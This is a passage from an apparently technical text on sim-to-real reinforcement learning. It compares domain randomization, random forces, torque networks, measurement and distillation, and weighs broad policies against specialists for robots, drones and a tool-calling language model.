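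| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% |

Random forces led by about 1.8 standard errors in reaching and 3.6 in pushing. But the randomized pushing policy succeeded in only 55% of simulated tests, compared with 100% for random forces, so it had partly failed to learn the task before transfer. Valassakis and colleagues allowed only limited tuning for each task and found no clear winner in the full results. They concluded that random forces worked at least as well under those conditions and were much easier to set up.

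Valassakis and colleagues found that policies with memory usually did worse than those without it. With domain randomization, for example, a recurrent policy reached the target in only 14% of real trials. This contrasts with the robot-hand results described earlier. They suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policy to learn much about its world, or that the recurrent networks needed more tuning.

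### A different mismatch in every episode

Cha and colleagues made the extra torques behave more like a real modelling error. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network random weights $\phi$. At every step, the network then computes extra torques from the robot's state $s$:

$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma \tanh\big(f_\phi(s)\big).$$

The limit $\sigma$ is 50 newton-metres for each joint, and the program also pushes the body with up to 80 newtons. Because the network's weights stay fixed during an episode, the same state always produces the same extra torque, as a real spring would. The network is not trained, unlike the adversaries in the previous section. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torques, so that the policy still learns a proper gait.

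The team compared this method with domain randomization and with a version of random forces that also varied motor strength. All three varied the delay of commands by up to 10 milliseconds. The table gives the average forward speed in simulation when the commanded speed was 0.8 metres per second.

| Test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal settings | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
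| Highest damping and friction in the joints | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | all 3 policies fell within 6 s | 2 of 3 policies fell within 60 s | 0.47, no falls |

None of the policies had trained with springs or soft ground. The torque networks helped most with these effects, although with springs the robot walked at less than half the commanded speed. The comparison probably exaggerates their advantage over domain randomization, because the randomized policies reached only about half the commanded speed even with nominal settings.

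The new method also did best in the test with slightly wider ranges, where its success rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.4%. Random forces did worse than domain randomization in that test, with their success rate falling from 82.3% to 77.9%. Random forces therefore don't reliably replace randomized settings when the error is in a setting.

On the real robot, policies from all three methods walked across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor with similar accuracy. The team then fitted heavier feet with different contact behaviour, added batteries to the body and sent the robot across a gym mat 6 cm thick. All the policies trained with domain randomization fell, those trained with random forces had mixed results, and all those trained with torque networks made it across. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Each method had only three training runs, and the mat was at most two metres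 long, which takes five seconds to walk at the commanded speed.

### Learning the mismatch from real data

Engineers can also record the real robot and train a network to predict the extra torque that would make the simulator match the recordings. This gives one correction for one robot, whereas Cha's method prepares the policy for many possible errors, most of which the robot doesn't have. With a good correction, the policy should therefore be able to act less cautiously, but the correction covers only what the recordings show.

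The recordings can be hard to get. Cha and colleagues cite one 2019 method that requires measuring torque on the far side of the gears, which many robots can't do, and another that requires a policy that already partly works. They didn't compare their own method with a learned correction, so their results don't show which is better.

### Language models that use software tools

Researchers have recently tried domain randomization on software agents too. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model, given a request and a list of software tools such as a weather service, calls the right tool with the right inputs. The benchmark applies 22 kinds of changes to 199 tasks from five older tests, producing 3,522 altered versions.

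The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion weights on about 4,000 disturbed tasks. They compared it with a model trained by the same method on undisturbed tasks. Training included 16 of the 22 disturbances and left out the six runtime errors, in which the first tool call returns an error message and the model gets another turn. The table shows the accuracy of both trained models and the original model.

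| Disturbance | In training? | Original model | Trained on undisturbed tasks | Trained on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typing errors and rewording | Yes | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Distractor tools, mostly with the same name as the right one | Yes | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | Yes | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | No | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

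Training on disturbed tasks instead of undisturbed ones reduced the loss caused by runtime errors from 31.5 to 23.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues think the model became more persistent. After an error, it gave up without calling a tool in about 240 cases, down from 380. It also made about 34 more wrong calls, so roughly three quarters of the drop in giving up turned into correct answers.

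This result is less surprising when compared with the original model, because training on undisturbed tasks had made the model worse at handling runtime errors, and about half of the later gain only restored what it had lost. The scoring also favours persistence, because repeating the correct call earns full credit after every type of error, although in practice repeating a call after a refused login might achieve nothing.

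Another test measured how much training on one kind of disturbance helps with another. Training only on wording changes and distractor tools raised accuracy with misleading names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training of the same size that included those misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%, so training only on the other disturbances gave a little over a third of that gain.

Distractor tools lowered the model's score by 14.3 points after training on undisturbed tasks and by 14.7 after training on disturbed ones, even though the disturbed training included such tools. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell these tools apart. Results from other models fit this explanation. In one family, the drop shrank from 15.6 points with 8 billion weights to 9.0 with 14 billion, and disappeared with 32 billion.

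Broad training seems to help with an unfamiliar problem when the policy has already practised the right response. For example, retrying can help after many kinds of software error, and a humanoid that has learned to recover from random torques can use the same skill on a soft mat. But varied practice can't make up for an ability the model lacks or for missing information, such as the roots that never appeared in the bicycle robot's height map.

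## How much performance does a broad policy give up against a specialist?

A policy trained for many environments usually does worse in any one of them than a policy trained for that one alone. In direct comparisons on racing drones and humanoid robots, one broad policy scored about 15% to 23% lower than specialists. The long-memory *LocoFormer* policy came within about 3% of its specialists in simulation. Some loss is unavoidable when nobody knows the real environment in advance. The rest comes mostly from policies that can't use what they observe or haven't finished learning.

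### Comparing with the right policy

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained a single network to race both a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter. On the simulated 5-inch drone, its average return was 76.8, 23% lower than the 99.4 achieved by a policy trained for that drone. A policy trained only for the 3-inch drone scored −1.8 on the 5-inch drone and crashed every time.

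Many experiments compare a randomized policy only with a baseline trained in a world that differs from the test world. Peng and colleagues compared their randomized robot arm with a policy trained in one world, and *EPOpt* compared its hopper with a baseline trained with average parameters. These comparisons measure how much randomization helps, but not how much performance it gives up against a specialist. Measuring that loss requires training a specialist in the test world, with the same algorithm and tuning effort, and running both policies there.

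The comparison also depends on what counts as equal resources. OpenAI's robot hand needed over 30 times as much simulated experience with randomization as without it, so a broad policy given the same experience as a specialist may do worse only because it is still learning. Training both until they stop improving removes this handicap. But a company with twenty different robots would need twenty specialists and only one broad policy, so the broad policy can take less training in total.

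Nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do on a real machine, but engineers can compare the broad policy with the best controller anyone has run on that machine. The best possible policy would do at least as well as that controller, so the broad policy's regret is at least as large as the gap they measure.

### Where the loss comes from

The average regret of a broad policy has three parts. To separate them, we compare four returns in each world $\xi$:

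- the specialist's return, $V^*(\xi)$
- the return of $\pi_{\text{mem}}$, the memory policy with the highest average return over all the worlds
- the return of $\pi_{\text{form}}$, the best policy of the form the engineers chose, such as a small network without memory
- the return of $\hat\pi$, the policy that training actually produced

With every average running over the randomization distribution, the regret is

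$$\mathbb{E}[V^* - J(\hat\pi)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V^* - J(\pi_{\text{mem}})]}_{\text{finding out the world}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{mem}}) - J(\pi_{\text{form}})]}_{\text{limited form}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{form}}) - J(\hat\pi)]}_{\text{incomplete training}}.$$

None of these parts can be negative, because no policy beats the specialist in its own world, $\pi_{\text{mem}}$ is the best of all policies, including those with a limited form, and $\pi_{\text{form}}$ is the best of its form. In the two-world example with reward rates of 70% and 30%, the specialist earns 7, the best memory policy earns 6.1 and every memoryless policy earns 5. Of the 2 that a memoryless policy loses, 0.9 is what even the best memory policy loses because it has to find out which world it is in, and the other 1.1 is due to the memoryless policy's limited form.

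The split holds only on average. In a single world, such as the real one, a half-trained policy may happen to do better than the policy with the best average performance.

Longer training reduces the performance lost to incomplete training. More computation can also reduce the loss from a policy's limited form, because it allows a larger network or a longer memory, although the robot's own computer has to be fast enough to run it. No amount of simulation will reduce the performance lost in identifying which world the policy is running in, because that loss depends on how varied the worlds are, what the sensors reveal and how long the task lasts. Engineers can reduce it by measuring the robot beforehand or adding sensors.

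Optimizing for the worst case adds a separate loss. Even a perfectly computed worst-case policy can't have a higher average return than the policy that is best on average. In the example with three floors, the worst-case policy averaged 46.7 and the best policy for the average got 68.3. Slow walking, the robust choice, gave up a third of the nominal return. More computation can't remove this loss because it comes from guaranteeing worst-case performance, but a smaller uncertainty set can reduce it.

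### Measuring a pendulum or widening the range

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested whether it is better to measure a system or to train on a wider range. They used a simulated pendulum in place of a real robot. Its hidden mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the designers' guess was 1.0 for both. They varied two things:

- **Identification rollouts.** In 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 trial runs, random motor torques swung the hidden pendulum while a noisy sensor recorded its speed. A program then chose the mass and length that best predicted the speed one step later.
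- **Width of the randomization.** Each training episode drew the mass and length from a band around the estimate. The band extended 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% in each direction.

For each of the 25 combinations, they trained ten policies with soft actor-critic for 75,000 steps, then ran them on the hidden pendulum. They also trained ten policies on the whole plausible range, from 0.3 to 3.0 for both mass and length, without using any measurements. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

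| Identification rollouts | Training worlds | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The designers' guess | −771 |
| 0 | The guess, varied by 20% | −717 |
| 0 | The guess, varied by 50% | −764 |
| 0 | The whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | The estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | The estimate | −344 |
| 50 | The estimate | −337 |

Ten rollouts closed most of the gap, and forty more added almost nothing. At every nonzero number of rollouts, randomizing around the estimate lowered performance, by 18 to 35 points with a 20% band and by 165 to 198 points with a 50% band. The 95% confidence intervals for these losses all exclude zero. With no rollouts, the differences between the bands could easily be due to chance.

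Policies trained on the whole plausible range did about 410 points worse than policies trained on the best estimate. The range includes the true pendulum, so its absence from training doesn't explain the gap.

Rizvi and Tomar repeated part of the experiment with other settings and five seeds. Measuring always helped, and the widest range always did harm when combined with 50 rollouts. Five rollouts were enough with half the sensor noise, but twice the noise required about 50. When the true pendulum was further from the designers' guess, widening the range helped without measurements, because only a wide range came near the true values.

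This is strong evidence against keeping a wide range after measuring, at least for this pendulum. It also fits Fujinami and colleagues' analysis of linear systems, in which randomization used data efficiently only because its range shrank as data accumulated. In the pendulum experiment, the 50% band was as wide relative to the estimate after fifty rollouts as after five.

The regret of the policies trained on the whole range was at least about 410 points, because a specialist trained on the true mass and length must do at least as well as the best policies in the table. The exact regret is unknown because nobody trained a policy on the true values, and even after fifty rollouts the estimates had an average error of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

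Much of that regret may have causes other than the need to identify the environment. Rizvi and Tomar describe a standard soft actor-critic policy and mention no memory or record of past states. Such a policy can't use the first few swings to judge how heavy the pendulum is. A policy with memory might have recovered part of the loss. The policies trained on wide ranges may also have needed more than 75,000 steps, and the motor could barely control some of the pendulums they trained on.

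The test conditions also favoured measurement, because only two quantities were unknown, both could be estimated from the recordings, and the training simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly. Real robots have delays, play in their gears and other effects that cannot be reproduced by adjusting mass and length. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable on such robots, and limit their conclusion to parameters that engineers can identify.

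### Wider ranges in other experiments

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested five levels of randomization on 18 simulated tasks, including walking, hopping and balancing a pole. The algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its world and plans with it. Body mass varied by up to 15% at the narrowest level and from 0.5 to 1.8 times nominal at the widest. Damping, motor strength, friction and the lengths of the body parts varied too.

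Each policy ran in 15 worlds close to the nominal one and 15 further away. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none benefited consistently more than the others. In the nearby worlds, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, but widening it further could reduce the gain. In the distant worlds, the two widest levels didn't consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only the widest two fully covered those worlds. In a task where a finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well even though the distant worlds lay outside its range.

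Including the test world in the training range is therefore not enough for a good result. A wider range also makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each kind of world. The comparison doesn't show how much regret this causes, because Hamed and colleagues trained no specialists for the test worlds. They also selected the best training run for each setting, which could hide how often training fails with wide ranges.

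*Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, 2022) shows both the benefit and the drawback of randomization in an experiment on a real industrial arm. The arm used two joints to move its tip to a target and keep it there. The researchers randomized sensor delay, motor response and noise over deliberately unrealistic ranges, with delays of up to a second. All policies trained for 40 million steps and received only the current state as input.

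During training, the joints could turn at up to 1 radian per second in one set of runs and up to about a third of that speed in the other. Every test used the lower limit. The table shows the average reward of five policies in the simulator without randomization, and the reward of a selected policy on the real arm. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Fast joints: simulator | Fast joints: real arm | Slow joints: simulator | Slow joints: real arm |
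|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −77.1 | −142.5 | −84.2 | −129.1 |
| Everything randomized from the start | −107.0 | −109.1 | −210.3 | −197.2 |
| No randomization first, then one setting at a time | −81.0 | −113.0 to −132.7 | −81.7 | −115.2 to −135.2 |

In the simulator, the policy trained without randomization is the specialist. Full randomization lowered the simulator score by 30 points when training used fast joints, but raised the score on the real arm by 33 points. A conventional program that calculates joint movements from the arm's geometry scored −77.5 on the real arm. The randomized policy was the best of the learned policies, but it scored about 32 points below that program, so its regret on the real arm was at least that large.

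With slow joints, the arm took longer to explore its surroundings, and the fully randomized policy had not learned the task well after the same number of steps. In both places, it did worse than the policy trained without randomization. Incomplete training probably explains most of this loss, because the randomization ranges were the same as before. The results for the real arm are only suggestive, since they come from one selected policy per method or training order and Josifovski and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

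Results for small drones are similar. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports that a real drone flew level and stably after training with little or no randomization, but was less accurate, mainly in height. Very high randomization significantly degraded its control. The paper recommends varying mass, inertia and the motor settings by 10% to 20%.

### One controller for several machines

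Ferede and colleagues directly compared a broad policy with specialists on the two racing drones, both in simulation and in flight. They measured both drones and trained four specialists for each, varying the measured values by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained the broad policy on ranges meant to include both drones. All the policies used the same small network without memory and were trained for 100 million steps. The real-flight results are averages over three 12-second flights.

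| Policy | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no randomization | 78.6 | 8.1 | 99.4 | 13.0 |
| Specialist, 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 | 92.8 | 72.2 |
| Specialist, 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 88.3 | 71.3 |
| Specialist, 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 62.9 |
| Broad policy | 64.7 | 49.3 | 76.8 | 61.1 |

In simulation, the broad policy earned 18% less reward than the best specialist on the smaller drone and 23% less on the larger one. In real flight, it earned 17% and 15% less than the best specialists. The specialists trained without randomization had the highest returns in simulation but soon failed to pass through the gates in real flight. They had been trained on the measured model, which differed from the real drones.

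This result limits what we can conclude from the pendulum experiment, where the best choice after measuring was no randomization. Ferede and colleagues also measured their drones, but their policies still needed some randomization to work in reality, and 10% gave the highest return of the widths they tried.

To find out why the broad policy lost performance, Ferede and colleagues also gave it its recent actions, its recent states or the drone's true parameters as extra inputs, but none clearly helped. In principle, a policy given the true parameters can behave like the right specialist on every drone. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that the main problem was incomplete training or the small network rather than missing information. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training, better tuning or a different way of describing the parameters might help.

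Humanoid robots differ more from one another than these two drones do. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on randomly generated humanoids with 12 to 32 working joints. They then tested it on simulated models of 12 existing robots not used in training. The policy received the last five sets of sensor readings, so its memory was very short.

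The broad policy reached about 85% of the return of specialists trained on each robot. Neither the broad policy nor the specialists fell in the tests. The broad policy followed speed commands less accurately, with an average error in forward speed of 0.084 metres per second compared with 0.060 for the specialists, but it controlled the angle of the pelvis and the turning of the waist more accurately.

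The way the program generates robots also affects how much performance a broad policy loses. Changing mass and inertia independently can produce bodies that couldn't exist, so Xue and colleagues varied them together to keep every body physically possible. A policy trained on cruder variations, which treated each body part as a box, worked on only a few of the test robots.

The broad policy also walked on seven real humanoids without further training, but its error in forward speed was 27% to 108% larger than in simulation. The real-world tests included no specialists, so this increase measures the gap between simulation and reality, not how much performance a broad policy gives up against a specialist.

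How much performance a broad policy loses also depends on how difficult the environment is. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) compares a general walking policy with specialists for single terrains across 1,681 combinations of forward and turning speed. The specialists followed a wider range of commands, especially fast ones, but the difference was less than 5% on flat ground.

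### When the broad policy wins

By definition, no policy can beat the true specialist. But experiments use trained specialists, which have some regret of their own. If $\hat\pi_\xi$ is the specialist that training produced for world $\xi$, then the loss an experiment measures is

$$J(\hat\pi_\xi, \xi) - J(\hat\pi, \xi) = \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi, \xi) - \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi_\xi, \xi).$$

Suppose the best possible return is 100, the broad policy earns 85, and the trained specialist earns 80. Compared with the specialist, the broad policy appears to gain 5 points, but its true regret is 15.

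A specialist can perform poorly because its own environment is hard to learn in. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trains humanoid robots to stand up after a fall, and compares a policy shared across seven robots with specialists trained with the same settings. Each specialist was trained ten times, and each policy had 100 attempts. The shared policy succeeded in more than 58% of attempts on every robot and more than 80% on four of the seven, with only a modest overall loss in performance. On the NUGUS robot, the specialist never learned to get up, but the shared policy could. The shared policy had probably learned useful movements on robots for which standing up is easier.

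The same advantage appeared when Xue and colleagues continued training their broad policy on each robot separately. It learned faster than a specialist starting from scratch and ended with a return about 10% higher, so the original specialists were well short of the best possible policy. The broad policy earned about 77% of the fine-tuned policies' return, compared with 85% of the original specialists'. The fine-tuned policies had already trained on other robots, so the comparison doesn't show that they would outperform specialists given equal total experience.

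A specialist's training range can also be harder than it looks. In the drone simulations, the broad policy slightly outperformed both specialists trained with 30% randomization, even though its ranges covered two sizes of drone. This is probably because the strength of each motor's effect on the drone's rotation varied separately for the specialists, so their training included badly lopsided drones. For the broad policy, all four motors became stronger or weaker together, with only small differences between them.

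Keeping the motors similar in training may also have hurt the broad policy's performance. On the real 3-inch drone, the motors' measured effects on roll differed by more than the training allowed. The broad policy crashed in 5.4% of simulated runs with that drone, compared with 1.2% with the larger one.

A specialist trained in simulation can perform worse in reality than a broad policy because the simulation differs from the real world. This explains why the broad drone policy scored 49.3 in real flight, while the 3-inch specialist trained without randomization scored 8.1. This is an advantage for engineers, but it doesn't mean that training a broad policy has no performance penalty.

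### Reducing the loss

Measuring the robot first and randomizing only what remains uncertain is usually the easiest way to reduce the performance loss. Narrower ranges leave the policy less to infer and make training easier. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends this order for tasks that need precision, and advises keeping plausible links between parameters, which would avoid simulating unrealistically lopsided drones. Some randomization should remain for a real machine, because measured parameters can't capture effects that the simulator leaves out. Measuring also helps less if the machine changes from day to day or if one policy has to control many different machines.

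Engineers can also continue training on the real system, which can reduce all three parts of the loss on that system. Rizvi and Tomar cite a study in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a pendulum policy trained with randomization. But engineers need a way to measure reward on the machine, and exploration can damage it. Continued training on one machine may also worsen the policy's performance under other conditions, which matters if the payload or the floor later changes. The gains that Xue and colleagues reported came from fine-tuning in simulation, so they don't show how well continued training works on real humanoids.

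A third remedy is to train specialists separately and then combine them into one policy, a process known as *distillation*. In 2021, Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues (2021), in *Distilled Domain Randomization*, tested it as follows:

1. The program draws 8 or 16 worlds and trains one specialist, the teacher, in each.
2. A single student policy acts in every teacher's world.
3. The program changes the student's weights so that its actions become more like those of the teacher for that world, then repeats step 2.

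In distillation, each teacher has a simpler problem than a policy that trains in many worlds at once, because the teacher's world never changes. Brosseit and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary randomization, which they gave as many training iterations as all the teachers together. On three simulated walking robots, the distilled student did about as well as the alternatives or better. They also tested four policies per method on two real machines, with ten trials per policy on each machine. On a pendulum driven by a rotating arm, nearly all the policies worked. On a cart that had to swing up a pole, the policies trained with ordinary randomization failed to transfer. The distilled policies did better but still had some failures.

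*From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) applies a related idea to humanoids, training each expert on a group of movements instead of a different world. In a simulator that the policies hadn't trained in, the combined policy succeeded in 66.8% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the best existing method. The experts' worlds didn't differ, so this result supports distillation as a way to make learning easier but provides little evidence about unknown physics.

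Distillation mainly reduces the performance lost to incomplete training. Brosseit and colleagues' student policy had no memory, so it still had to choose one action even when the best action for the same observation differed between environments. The *RAPTOR* drone policy combined distillation with memory and, on one small drone, flew almost as accurately as a policy made for that drone.
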